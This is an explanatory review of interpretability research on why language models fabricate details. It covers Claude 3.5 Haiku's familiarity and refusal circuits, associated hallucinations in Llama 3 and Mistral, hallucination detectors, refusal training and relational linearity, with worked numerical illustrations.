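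The model named a random sport for Batkin, which suggests that the features taken from the Jordan prompt mostly affect whether the model answers, and that other parts of the model determine which answer it gives. If those features had carried facts about Jordan, the model should have said that Batkin plays basketball.

The reverse test gave a weaker result. Haiku sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" when the "known answer" features were turned down on the Jordan prompt. The user had asked for one word, which may explain why Haiku didn't produce a full apology.

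### Josh Batson and Andrej Karpathy

Josh Batson is a researcher at Anthropic and one of the study's authors. Asked to name one of his papers, Haiku apologises and says it can't do so with confidence. The graph looks much like Batkin's, with chat features and two "unknown name" features activating the "can't answer" group. None of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt are active. The researchers then turned those features on, which inhibited both the "unknown name" and "can't answer" groups, and Haiku gave a made-up response. The effect grew stronger as they turned the features up.

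Asked the same question about Karpathy, Haiku names "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous deep-learning paper that Karpathy did not co-write.

Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt are also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. They still inhibit the "unknown name" and "can't answer" groups enough that the model doesn't refuse. Lindsey and colleagues think the model then guesses a plausible paper title based on its knowledge that Karpathy works on deep learning.

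The researchers tested the inhibition directly by turning the "known answer" and "known entity" features down substantially. The "unknown name" and "can't answer" features then became more active, and Haiku eventually refused. They did not run a similar test of their account of how Haiku chose the title.

According to Anthropic's summary, these errors can occur when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. Karpathy does not fit that description, because the researchers assume the model knows his field when they explain the false title. He is better described as a partly known person.

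### A numerical illustration

A small model with invented values shows how recognition could win without a retrieved fact. Let $K$ be the strength of the features that signal familiarity, $U$ the strength of the "unknown name" features and $C$ the strength of the "can't answer" features:

$$U = \max(0,\; 4 - K)$$

$$C = \max(0,\; 5 + U - K)$$

The 4 is the input to $U$ from any name, and the 5 is the input to $C$ from any chat. Suppose the request for a paper title pushes the model towards answering with a strength of 4. The model then refuses if $C$ is above 4, and otherwise gives the title with the most support. Only the directions of the connections come from the study.

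| Invented researcher | $K$ | $U$ | $C$ | Support for a true title | Support for a famous title in the field | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 | Refuses |
| Partly known | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Gives the famous title, which is false |
| Well known | 9 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | Gives the true title |

The partly known researcher has less than half the familiarity of the well-known one, but that is enough to stop the refusal. The equation for $C$ doesn't include the support for each title, so the lack of a true title doesn't bring the refusal back.

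The example also behaves like Haiku when the familiarity signal $K$ is lowered. For the partly known researcher, lowering $K$ from 4 to 3 raises $C$ only to 3, and the model still answers. At $K = 2$, $C$ reaches 5 and the model refuses.

If $K$ rose only when the model had retrieved a true title, $K$ would be 0 for the partly known researcher and the model would refuse. The explanation therefore depends on what activates Haiku's "known answer" and "known entity" features. They were active on the Karpathy prompt even though the model gave a false title, which is evidence that they can activate without a correct fact.

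### How far the interventions can be trusted

Lindsey and colleagues report that they had to change the features' activity quite a lot, relative to its normal level, to produce interesting effects. They take this as a sign that their circuit captures only part of the mechanism.

Strong interventions are common with this method. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) used *circuit-tracer*, their public software library for building attribution graphs, to reproduce another of the Haiku results in Gemma 2 2B. They multiplied the features for Texas by −4 and set those for California to 10 times their original values to make the model name Sacramento rather than Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The need for high strengths is still a weakness, though not one specific to the refusal circuit, given how little Gemma 2's unknown-name latent did at natural strengths in Che and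 Li's tests.

The choice of layer adds to the problem. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they typically tried interventions at several layers and used the layer where the effect was largest. They also usually changed whole groups of features at once.

Unexpectedly, activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt did not make Haiku refuse. The illustration suggests a possible reason. Giving the well-known researcher the unknown researcher's $U$ of 4 leaves $C$ at 0, because a $K$ of 9 cancels both the 4 and the default input of 5. $U$ would have to exceed 8 to cause a refusal. Similarly, the "known answer" features in Haiku may still have been suppressing the "can't answer" group directly. The researchers don't offer this explanation, and it would need its own test, such as turning up "unknown name" and turning down "known answer" together.

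The Batkin graph explains only the first word of the apology. In Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei made every response start like a refusal by pushing the model's internal activity in one direction, but only about a third ended up as refusals. Most of the others went on to give an answer. Forcing the opening words without changing the internal activity produced the same proportion of refusals. A graph of the first word may therefore miss whatever makes the model complete its refusal.

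Another of Kazei's experiments supports the idea of separate routes. Pushing Qwen3-1.7B away from refusal turned most refusals into false answers but left already correct answers intact. In that model too, changing the willingness to answer does not seem to damage the facts the model uses to answer.

### Why the results differ from Gemma 2

Kazei writes that the Haiku study confirmed a finding from Gemma 2 that features for known entities suppress refusals. Both studies did find that models represent familiarity and that changing those representations can change refusals, but they differ on which signal has the larger effect.

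| Intervention | Gemma 2 2B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Turn up familiarity for an unknown name | Refusals fall only slightly | Invents a sport for Batkin and makes up a response about Batson |
| Turn down familiarity for a known name | No result reported | Sometimes hedges on Jordan and eventually refuses on Karpathy |
| Turn up unfamiliarity for a known name | Refuses to give LeBron James's birthplace | Does not refuse on Jordan |
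| Remove or turn down unfamiliarity for an unknown name | Refusals fall sharply | Claims that Batkin plays chess |

Part of the difference may come from how often each model refuses to begin with. Haiku refused to answer about both Batkin and Batson, so the familiarity features had a refusal to remove. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined only about a third of Che and Li's questions about unknown entities, so an unfamiliarity signal has more room to add refusals than a familiarity signal has to remove them.

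Another difference between the interventions is that Ferrando and colleagues steered with one latent at a time, while the Haiku researchers changed groups of features, including "known answer" features that may be closer to the decision to respond. Ferrando and colleagues also steered Gemma 2 both at the name and at the end of the user's turn. At those later tokens, the unknown-name direction may have acted more like Haiku's "can't answer" features than its "unknown name" features. If so, the table partly compares signals from different stages of processing.

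Ferrando and colleagues measured refusal rates in Gemma 2, whereas Lindsey and colleagues traced a longer chain of causes in Haiku on a handful of prompts. Lindsey's team showed that familiarity features can suppress refusal in Haiku, but did not report a rate to compare with Gemma 2's.

An informal attempt to reproduce the Haiku result in the base version of Gemma 2 2B provides little evidence about the mechanism. It added 4,697 features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Batkin to the Batkin prompt, at twice their strength. The probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top prediction. But those features include everything the model associates with Jordan, most obviously basketball, so the result would look the same even if the model had no recognition signal. The base model also has no default refusal to suppress.

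In the same experiment, 106 features were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the unknown names. Removing them had less effect than removing a larger random set of features, so they did not appear to form a general recognition circuit.

### From one fabrication to a general cause

Karpathy is the only real person in the study's examples about whom Haiku invented a detail without the researchers intervening on the model. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. They make no claim about how many of Haiku's fabrications arise in this way, and they expect that more advanced models may track their own knowledge in more sophisticated ways.

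Turning down the familiarity features made Haiku refuse on the Karpathy prompt, but turning down "known answer" features also made it hedge about Jordan, where its original answer had been right. These features therefore seem to support answering in general, whether or not the answer is right. They help explain why Haiku didn't refuse on the Karpathy prompt, but not why it had no correct title to give.

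A stronger test would use several hundred researchers for whom Haiku fails to name a real paper. If recognition causes fabrication, the model should invent titles more often for people whose names activate the familiarity features more strongly, and refuse more often for the others. Small changes to those features, within their normal range, should then change how often it invents titles. The Batson and Karpathy prompts compare only two people, who differ in much more than how familiar their names are.

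Another possible explanation for the Karpathy answer is that Haiku had stored the title of one of his papers but failed to retrieve it. This is quite plausible because he has written widely cited papers. In that case, the familiarity features would have correctly indicated that the model knew his work, and the error would have been in recall. Asking for his papers in several other ways would help to check this, since a stored title might appear in at least one of the answers.

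The false title may also come more from a strong association than from familiarity with Karpathy's name. He is known for work on deep learning and co-authored a different paper with "ImageNet" in its title, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. A strong but wrong candidate might itself have activated the "known answer" features, in which case the association would explain both why Haiku answered and which title it gave. Alternatively, the familiar name may have suppressed the refusal, and the association only supplied the title. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to weaken the link between Karpathy and ImageNet while keeping his name familiar, and see whether Haiku refuses or names another paper.

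## False details built from real associations in Llama 3 and Mistral

*Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides false answers into two kinds. An associated hallucination depends strongly on what the model has learned about the person. One example is the false answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. He lived and taught law there for years, but he was born in Honolulu. An unassociated hallucination depends little on the person named, such as the false answer that a woman called Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, from a model that has learned nothing about her.

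Their main claim is that a model produces associated errors by the same recall process as correct answers. If that is right, the model's internal activity should look much the same in both cases, and detectors that use this activity should be poor at telling these errors from correct answers. The false ImageNet title that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave for Andrej Karpathy may be an error of this kind.

### Sorting errors by how much the name matters

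Cheang and colleagues studied Meta's Llama 3 8B and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B v0.3. Both are base models, so these experiments can't show a familiar name suppressing a refusal.

The researchers asked for the father, mother, spouse or date of birth of people in Wikidata, using prompts such as "The name of the father of Joe Biden is". They wanted attributes with one clear answer that a model can't easily guess, which ruled out citizenship, for example. A program compared the name or date in each answer with the one in Wikidata, and a larger language model judged the answers that the program couldn't match.

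To classify the wrong answers, the researchers ran each prompt twice. In the second run they blocked attention from the name, so the model had to predict the next token from the rest of the sentence. They then measured how far the output had shifted, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t P(t)\log_2\frac{P(t)}{M(t)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_t Q(t)\log_2\frac{Q(t)}{M(t)}$$

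$P(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ when the model can use the name, $Q(t)$ is its probability when the name is blocked, and $M(t)$ is the average of the two. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common.

Suppose a model assigns probability to only two first names for someone's father, James and Peter. With the person's name available, it gives James 80% and Peter 20%. Blocking the name swaps those probabilities, and the divergence is 0.28. For another person, blocking the name lowers the probability of James from 30% to 20%, and the divergence is only 0.01.

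The researchers assumed that correct answers depend on the name, so they called a wrong answer associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers. If that average were 0.2 in the example, a wrong answer about the first person would be associated and one about the second would be unassociated.

| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
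| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors make up 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off, which is quite strict because it is the average for correct answers. Many correct answers must fall below that average, so an error can depend on the name about as much as an ordinary correct answer does and still count as unassociated.

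The test also can't distinguish knowledge of the person from associations with part of the name. A surname such as Kowalski makes the model more likely to give the father a Polish first name, even if this particular Kowalski never appeared in its training data. Blocking the name would remove that hint and change the output.

### Similar activity behind true and false answers

Cheang and colleagues tested which parts of the model each kind of answer depends on. They corrupted the vectors at the name, blocked attention from the last position to the name a few layers at a time, and corrupted the vectors at the last position. For correct answers, the results matched the route that Geva and colleagues had traced from the name to the last position. Associated errors depended on the same parts of the model. All three interventions had less effect on unassociated errors.

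The groups already differed in the early layers, before the model had moved any information to the last position. In Llama, the vectors at the name were about 0.99 times as long for associated errors as for correct answers. For unassociated errors, the ratio was about 0.96 from the first layer and about 0.95 in layers 10 to 15. The researchers trace this gap to the MLPs, which produce larger outputs when the incoming vector lines up with the directions their weights amplify most. In both models, the vectors for names behind unassociated errors lined up less well, probably because the models had seen too little text about these people to learn good representations of them. Nanda and colleagues had also found that known names produce larger MLP outputs in Pythia.

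A gap of 4 or 5% is small, and it may not reflect familiarity alone. In the prompt "The name of the father of Joe Biden is", the word "father" comes before the name, so the vector at "Biden" can already reflect that the prompt is about his father. The gap could therefore partly come from whether the model has stored the requested fact.

Wikipedia page views provide a check from outside the model, since they roughly indicate how often a person appears in the training text. Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three bins by monthly views. In the lowest bin, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and only 1% were associated errors, which leaves about 5% correct. In the highest bin, associated errors rose to 14% of answers. Correct answers also became more common, but when a model makes a mistake about a popular person, the mistake is more likely to draw on something it has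 learned about them.

The groups differ much more once the information reaches the last position. In the early layers, the vectors there were all alike, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means that two vectors point the same way). By layer 25, similarity had dropped to about 0.2 among both correct answers and associated errors, because each name had pushed the vector in its own direction. It was still about 0.5 among unassociated errors, because those vectors had received less information from the name and stayed closer to what the sentence template produces alone.

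The researchers also measured how cleanly the groups separate, using the silhouette coefficient, which is near 1 for well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama, it was 0.40 between correct answers and unassociated errors, and 0.002 between correct answers and associated errors. The model also spread its output probability over many plausible names when it made unassociated errors, but concentrated it on a few both when it was right and when it made associated errors.

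### What detectors miss

If internal activity mostly reflects how much the model draws on a person's name, a detector built on that activity should catch unassociated errors and miss associated ones. To check this, Cheang and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, tested them on 200 of each, and repeated the process with five random selections. They also tried two simpler scores, the probability the model gave its answer and the person's popularity. The table gives the AUROC for each method in Llama, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

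| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors at the end of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last position to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Vector at the last position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The best probe in Mistral reached 0.63 for associated errors and 0.92 for unassociated ones. Sampling several answers to the same question didn't help much with associated errors either. The researchers sampled five answers to each prompt and scored their agreement, which gave an AUROC of 0.62 for associated errors and 0.84 for unassociated ones in Llama. A model with a strong false association tends to repeat it, so consistency is weak evidence that the answer is true.

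The probe for associated errors had an AUROC of 0.69, which would make it a poor filter. At the middle threshold, it caught 60% of associated errors but also flagged 32% of correct answers. If those rates held for Llama's full counts, the probe would flag about 845 associated errors and 1,125 correct answers. The probe for unassociated errors caught 87% of them and flagged only 7.5% of correct answers.

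Still, 0.69 is clearly better than guessing, so the model's activity carries some information about which associations are false. The original title, with its capitalised "NOT", went too far. The revised paper, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2026), appeared at a conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. Its subtitle, which says that internal states "mainly" reflect recall rather than truthfulness, describes the results better.

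A probe might also do better if it were applied after the model had written its answer. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the key words of written answers in 12 models, including the two that Cheang and colleagues used. For some answers, the probe's prediction changed when the researchers blocked attention from the key words of the question. For others, it barely changed even when they deleted the question, so the answer itself must contain some evidence of whether it is true.

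That extra evidence may help least with associated errors, which are mostly about popular people. The probes depended on information from the question mainly when the answer concerned popular entities, and more often on the answer alone when it concerned obscure ones. The comparison is indirect, because Luo and colleagues grouped answers by what the probe depended on, not by what the model's answer depended on.

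Neither study controlled which associations the models learned. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, controlled them by inventing 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They trained small GPT-2-like models on some of these profiles. In each version of the data, a surname determined an attribute with probability $\rho$, and otherwise the attribute was random. Some detectors of false answers worked well when $\rho$ was 0, but most had failed by 0.9. Because the researchers changed only $\rho$, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of errors a model happened to make. It also confirms that a familiar surname can be enough to make a false answer hard to detect.

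Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in two larger models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They measured how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. Detectors got steadily worse as this overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap. Overlap is only a proxy for a misleading association, since true facts also connect things that appear together.

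Another way to detect these errors is to change the question and see whether the answer changes. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports that, in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, altering keywords in the question is particularly effective for detecting errors caused by competing associations. Methods based on the model's internal activity or uncertainty did better on school mathematics problems, and no family of detectors was best on every benchmark. Because different errors leave different traces, a detector's average score depends on which errors are in the test. In Cheang and colleagues' tests on Llama, probes trained and tested on a mixture of associated and unassociated errors scored about 0.8, compared with about 0.9 on unassociated errors alone.

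### Training the models to refuse

Developers can also train a model to decline questions it would get wrong. Cheang and colleagues tried this in two training runs. In one, they replaced the answers to 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors with stock refusals, and kept the original answers to 1,000 questions the model had got right. In the other, they did the same with associated errors. They then tested each trained model on 200 questions of each kind.

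After Llama was trained to refuse questions that had produced unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of questions that had produced associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of questions it had originally answered correctly. With 200 questions in each group, the difference between 28% and 29.5% is within sampling error, so the model had not learned to distinguish false associations from correct facts.

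A model trained directly on associated errors did not do much better, refusing 33% of new associated errors and 23.5% of unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues argue that unassociated errors share a region of the model's internal activity, so learning to refuse some can carry over to others, while associated errors are scattered because each reflects a different person. This fits the similarity measurements, but the training was also light, with a single pass through 2,000 examples that adjusted only small add-on matrices. Longer training on more examples might generalise better.

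The uneven refusal rates would change which errors remain. Suppose a developer could refuse 33% of Llama's associated errors and 82% of its unassociated errors:

$$1{,}406 \times (1 - 0.33) \approx 942$$

$$7{,}381 \times (1 - 0.82) \approx 1{,}329$$

| | Before refusal training | After refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 942 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 1,329 |
| Associated share of all errors | 16% | 41% |

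This is only an illustration, because it combines rates from two separately trained models. Using only the rates from the model trained on unassociated errors gives a similar result. About 1,012 associated and 1,329 unassociated errors would remain, so 43% of the remaining errors would be associated. At those rates, the model would also refuse about 1,034 of the 3,506 questions that Llama had answered correctly.

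In the illustration, the total number of errors falls by about three-quarters, but the remaining errors are more often about popular people, and detectors are worse at catching them. Someone who has seen the model decline to answer questions about obscure people might trust its answers about better-known people too much.

*HACK* (2025) reports that some methods for reducing hallucination do well on average but fail disproportionately on errors that models make confidently despite having the correct knowledge internally. These errors are not the same as associated errors, which Cheang and colleagues define without checking whether the model has stored the right answer.

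In their controlled experiments, Wang and colleagues also trained their small models to answer "I don't know" about people missing from the training data, then tested them on other missing people whose names came from the same distribution. The stronger the link between surnames and attributes, the less often the models refused. Accuracy on known people fell as well, and increasing the model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters didn't solve either problem.

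### How much the labels build in

The labelling method makes some of these similarities inevitable. Cheang and colleagues labelled errors as associated when hiding the name changed the output a lot, so we should expect attention to carry a lot of information from the name in those cases. This method probably also favours confident errors. With the name hidden, the model is likely to spread its predictions over many common names or dates, and a confident prediction differs more from that spread than an uncertain one does. Answer probability is therefore unlikely to separate associated errors from correct answers well.

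In reply, the researchers point out that interventions on other components agree with the attention results. This agreement only partly answers the objection, because information about the name can reach the last position only through attention. If attention to the name matters for an answer, corrupting the name's own vector should matter too.

The early-layer measurements are better evidence because the length of the vectors at the name doesn't depend on attention from the last position, and Wikipedia page views don't depend on the model at all. The labels also don't guarantee that the probes will fail. Even if true and false answers depended equally on the name, some other part of the vector could differ between them, and a probe could detect that difference, but the probes found only a weak one. Wang and colleagues didn't use attention to select the errors, and they also saw detectors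 fail.

Researchers could avoid the cut-off by comparing true and false answers with the same divergence. The probes may have detected unassociated errors so easily because those errors depend less on the name than most correct answers do. If the probes were also poor at separating true from false answers that depend equally little on the name, that would be strong evidence that they had been detecting dependence on the name.

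### Familiarity and false associations

These results help explain why a familiarity signal can't show whether a particular detail is true. Associated errors are mostly about popular people, and the model's early response to their names is about as strong as it is for people it gets right. If familiarity suppresses refusal in a chat model, it should do so for both groups. Llama's behaviour after refusal training fits this. It usually refused when the name had contributed little to the answer, and otherwise refused about 30% of questions, whether or not it had the right answer. But the researchers didn't test which internal signal the trained model used.

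*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) provides more direct evidence that familiarity can control refusal in a chat model. Brzezinka steered Google's Gemma-4-12B along one familiarity direction at a single layer. Steering towards unfamiliarity raised refusals for well-known Polish entities from 24% to 100%, and steering towards familiarity lowered refusals for unknown ones from 73% to zero. If a chat model's refusals depend on such a signal, it should decline many of the questions that lead to unassociated errors in a base model, but answer most of those that lead to associated errors. Brzezinka also cites Cheang and colleagues to support the view that these internal signals measure familiarity rather than truth.

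However, the two accounts disagree about what goes wrong. In the familiarity account, recall has failed and the model should have declined to answer. According to Cheang and colleagues, recall produces a wrong answer. A model that declined whenever it retrieved nothing would avoid the first kind of error, but it could still claim that Obama was born in Chicago.

The accounts also make different predictions. If false associations are the main cause, a model should invent details more often about people with a strong misleading association, such as a city where they lived for decades but were not born, than about equally familiar people without one. If familiarity is the main cause, the model should invent details even about people without a strong misleading association.

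Some of the unassociated errors in Cheang and colleagues' data, where the person's name contributes little to the false answer, probably fit the familiarity account better. A model may recognise a minor politician, associate no particular name with his father, and answer with a common first name. The labelling groups this error with errors about people the model doesn't know at all. Such cases may be quite common, because if the three popularity bins are equal in size, unassociated errors make up about 43% of Llama's answers in the upper two, where the people are better known.

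## Why the model picks one false detail over another

A familiarity signal may explain why a model answers when it should decline, but it doesn't explain why the model picks one false detail over another, or why it names chess, for example, as Michael Batkin's sport. The choice seems to depend partly on the kind of fact the user asks for and partly on which answers are common or closely linked to the name.

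### Relations that work like a formula

The statement that Miles Davis plays the trumpet, an example from *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025), links a subject (Davis) to an object (the trumpet) through a relation (playing an instrument). A model could store every such pair separately. But Hernandez and colleagues found in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) that for many relations, one formula leads from most subjects to their objects:

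$$\hat{o} = W_r s + b_r$$

Here $s$ is the vector at the end of the subject's name in a middle layer, and $\hat{o}$ estimates the vector from which the model predicts its answer. The matrix $W_r$ and the fixed vector $b_r$ depend on the relation $r$ but are the same for every subject. This formula is an affine map, and researchers call a relation linear if an affine map fits it well. For almost half of the relations that Hernandez and colleagues tested, the map's answer matched the model's more than 60% of the time. It matched less often for the others, which suggests that the model computes those in a more complicated way.

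These maps seem to suit facts about people particularly well. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports an average score of 0.69 for people and 0.44 for films, on subjects the researchers left out when fitting the maps. The score would be 1 if the right answer always ranked first, and 0.5 if it always ranked second.

An affine map returns a vector for any input vector, even the one for a made-up name. Suppose $s$ contains only two numbers, which measure how strongly a name is linked to jazz and to classical music, and the map for instruments gives the trumpet a score of 3 × jazz, the violin 3 × classical, and the piano jazz + classical + 1. The 1 comes from $b_r$, so the piano gets it for every musician.

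| Invented musician | Jazz | Classical | Trumpet | Violin | Piano | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar name | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | Piano |
| Name linked to jazz | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | Trumpet |
| Name linked to classical music | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | Violin |

The unfamiliar name contributes so little that the fixed term determines the answer. For a name linked to jazz, the map outputs "trumpet", so if the musician is a jazz pianist, a true association leads to a false detail. This is one way a model could produce the associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues described.

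### Invented names and fifteen relations

Lu, Liu and Schütze (2026) propose in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* that linear relations also make it harder for a model to detect that it lacks a fact. A linear map produces an object whether or not the model learned the pair, whereas a model that has to store each pair separately has nothing to retrieve for an unknown subject and can decline to answer.

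To test this, the researchers built SyntHal, a set of 3,000 questions about invented subjects, with 200 for each of 15 relations. Seven relations concern ordinary people: father, mother, occupation, instrument, sport, playing position and university. The others concern companies, landmarks, products, stars and superheroes. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata flagged possible matches with existing names in only five questions, all about superheroes. Because the subjects don't exist, any specific answer counts as a fabrication. A Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the responses into fabrications and refusals, and agreed with human labels on all 200 responses in a sample.

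The researchers measured linearity separately, on real subjects and objects. For each relation, they fitted an affine map to three-quarters of the pairs and tested it on the rest:

$$\Delta\cos_r = \text{average of } \left[\cos(\hat{o}_i, o_i) - \cos(s_i, o_i)\right]$$

For each held-out pair $i$, the first term measures how closely the predicted vector's direction matches that of the real object's vector. The second term subtracts the similarity that the subject and object had without the map. For example, if the map raises the similarity from 0.2 to 0.8, that pair contributes 0.6.

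The chat versions of all four models fabricated more on relations with higher linearity. The correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The original instruction asked for a single short phrase, and the last two columns show the results after the researchers changed that instruction.

| Model | Fabricated an answer | Correlation with linearity | 95% interval | Fabricated with no instruction | Fabricated when told to admit ignorance |
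|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 63.5% | 0.66 | 0.185 to 0.945 | 37.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 0.58 | 0.404 to 0.795 | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.0% | 0.84 | 0.666 to 0.940 | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.1% | 0.60 | 0.335 to 0.837 | 27.2% | 0% |

When Lu and colleagues left out each of the fifteen relations in turn, no correlation fell below 0.52, so the pattern doesn't depend on a single odd case. The study improves on its first version, from January 2026, which used only six relations and found correlations of 0.78 to 0.82, three of them short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

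But fifteen relations are too few to tell how strong the correlation is. A correlation of 0.58 would mean that linearity accounts for about a third of the variation between relations, and one of 0.84 would mean about 70%. For Gemma, the interval runs from almost no correlation to a nearly perfect one. The relations also overlap. A model probably handles questions about fathers and mothers in much the same way, so these fifteen relations provide less evidence than fifteen independent ones would.

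Linearity is also hard to separate from the number of possible answers. There are few professional sports but many possible fathers. A small set of answers may make a relation easier to fit with a linear map and make the model more likely to guess. Lu and colleagues checked this with the "effective number" of answers, which is lower when a few answers account for most cases. Together with which model was used, this number explained 61% of the variation in fabrication. Adding linearity raised the figure to 65%, an improvement that was not statistically significant (p = 0.088). Linearity remained significant with each of the five other controls they tried. However, these calculations pooled 60 points from four models, with the same 15 relations repeated for each model, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than reported.

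The wording of the prompt had a much bigger effect than any of this. When the researchers told the models to reply "I don't know" unless they knew the answer, fabrication nearly disappeared. So linear relations don't force a model to answer, whatever else they contribute. The test included only invented subjects, so it doesn't show how many questions about real people the models would have declined under the same instruction.

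These correlations concern whether the models answered, not which answer they gave. A separate analysis of 13,960 wrong answers about real subjects is more relevant to which detail a model picks. Gemini judged 80.9% of them to be plausible fillers, meaning the right kind of thing for the question, such as a profession when the question asked for one. One exception gave a vice-presidency at the publisher Condé Nast as someone's playing position. Plausible fillers were more common for linear relations, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82 across the same 15 relations. This fits the idea that a map can lead to the right category of answer even when it misses the right answer, but it doesn't explain why a model would pick the trumpet over the violin.

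Some evidence suggests that the maps predict individual answers. On real subjects, they predicted the first token of the model's answer 53 to 56% of the time, compared with 20% for always guessing the relation's most common answer. But Lu and colleagues ran this test only on questions the model had answered correctly. Researchers could apply the same maps to invented or partly known people and check whether they predict the model's specific false answers. If they do, the maps are a good candidate for the mechanism, although only an intervention could confirm it.

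The models answered questions about real subjects correctly more often for linear relations than for others. If the model does use something like an affine map, the process that produces false details about people it doesn't know also helps it answer correctly about real people, so removing it may make those answers less accurate.

### Wrong answers that are more popular than the right ones

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models fall back on common answers when they answer freely. They asked six chat models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured the popularity of each director, performer or city by counting its Wikipedia pages in different languages, and association by counting the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject of the question and the answer.

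About 40 to 70% of the wrong answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older ChatGPT model, were more popular than the true answer, depending on the dataset. About 20 to 40% of the wrong answers appeared with the subject of the question in more articles than the true answer did. For example, a model asked who directed a film might name a better-known director or the film's producer.

The second figure doesn't carry over well to the other five models. On films and songs, only 4.5 to 16% of their wrong answers appeared with the subject more often than the true answer did. On birthplaces, the only questions about people, the share was 33 to 47%. The bias towards popular answers was also strongest on birthplaces, where 69 to 79% of these models' wrong cities were more popular than the true one.

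ChatGPT's median popularity scores show how much the pattern depends on the question.

| | Film directors | Song performers | Players' birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer, when ChatGPT was right | 28 | 64 | 132 |
| True answer, when ChatGPT was wrong | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| ChatGPT's wrong answer | 5 | 39 | 186 |

For films, the typical wrong answer was much less popular than the true one, so a general preference for famous names can't explain those errors. For birthplaces, ChatGPT heavily favored big cities. Its 8,667 wrong answers included only about 1,150 different cities.

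More players come from big cities than from small towns, so a big city is a sensible guess when the model doesn't know a player's birthplace, and choosing one isn't necessarily a bias. The comparison also covers only questions that the model got wrong, and the table shows that their true answers were less popular to begin with. If a player comes from a small town, nearly any other place the model guesses will be more popular. A baseline would make the figures more informative. For each player the model got wrong, researchers could take the birthplace of another player chosen at random and count how often it is more popular than the true one. If that happened about 70% of the time, the model's preference for big cities would be no stronger than the real distribution of birthplaces would produce.

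Ni and colleagues also tested whether models are more confident in wrong answers that are closely associated with the question. They defined confidence as the average probability that the model gave to the words of its answer. Among ChatGPT's errors about films and songs, confidence rose with the number of Wikipedia articles that mentioned both the wrong answer and the subject of the question, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.66 after adjusting for popularity. For birthplaces, the only questions about people, the correlation was 0.04. Ni and colleagues think this is because players and cities rarely appear in the same article; the median was one article for both true and false birthplaces. They describe all these findings as correlational, and Wikipedia is only a stand-in for training data that they couldn't inspect.

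### Choosing between two scientists

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the effect of fame more directly by giving models two names to choose from. They took profiles of 9,090 scientists, removed the names, and used a text-comparison model to find pairs with very similar careers. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that fits both people, followed by one fact that rules out one of them. In one question, the model must choose whether Albert Einstein or Edward Witten is the theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a foreign member of the Royal Society, but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The answer is Witten.

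Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. When the researchers supplied both scientists' profiles, no model got more than 3.4% wrong. The models could therefore compare two people when given the facts, and most of the errors came from recalling or applying those facts.

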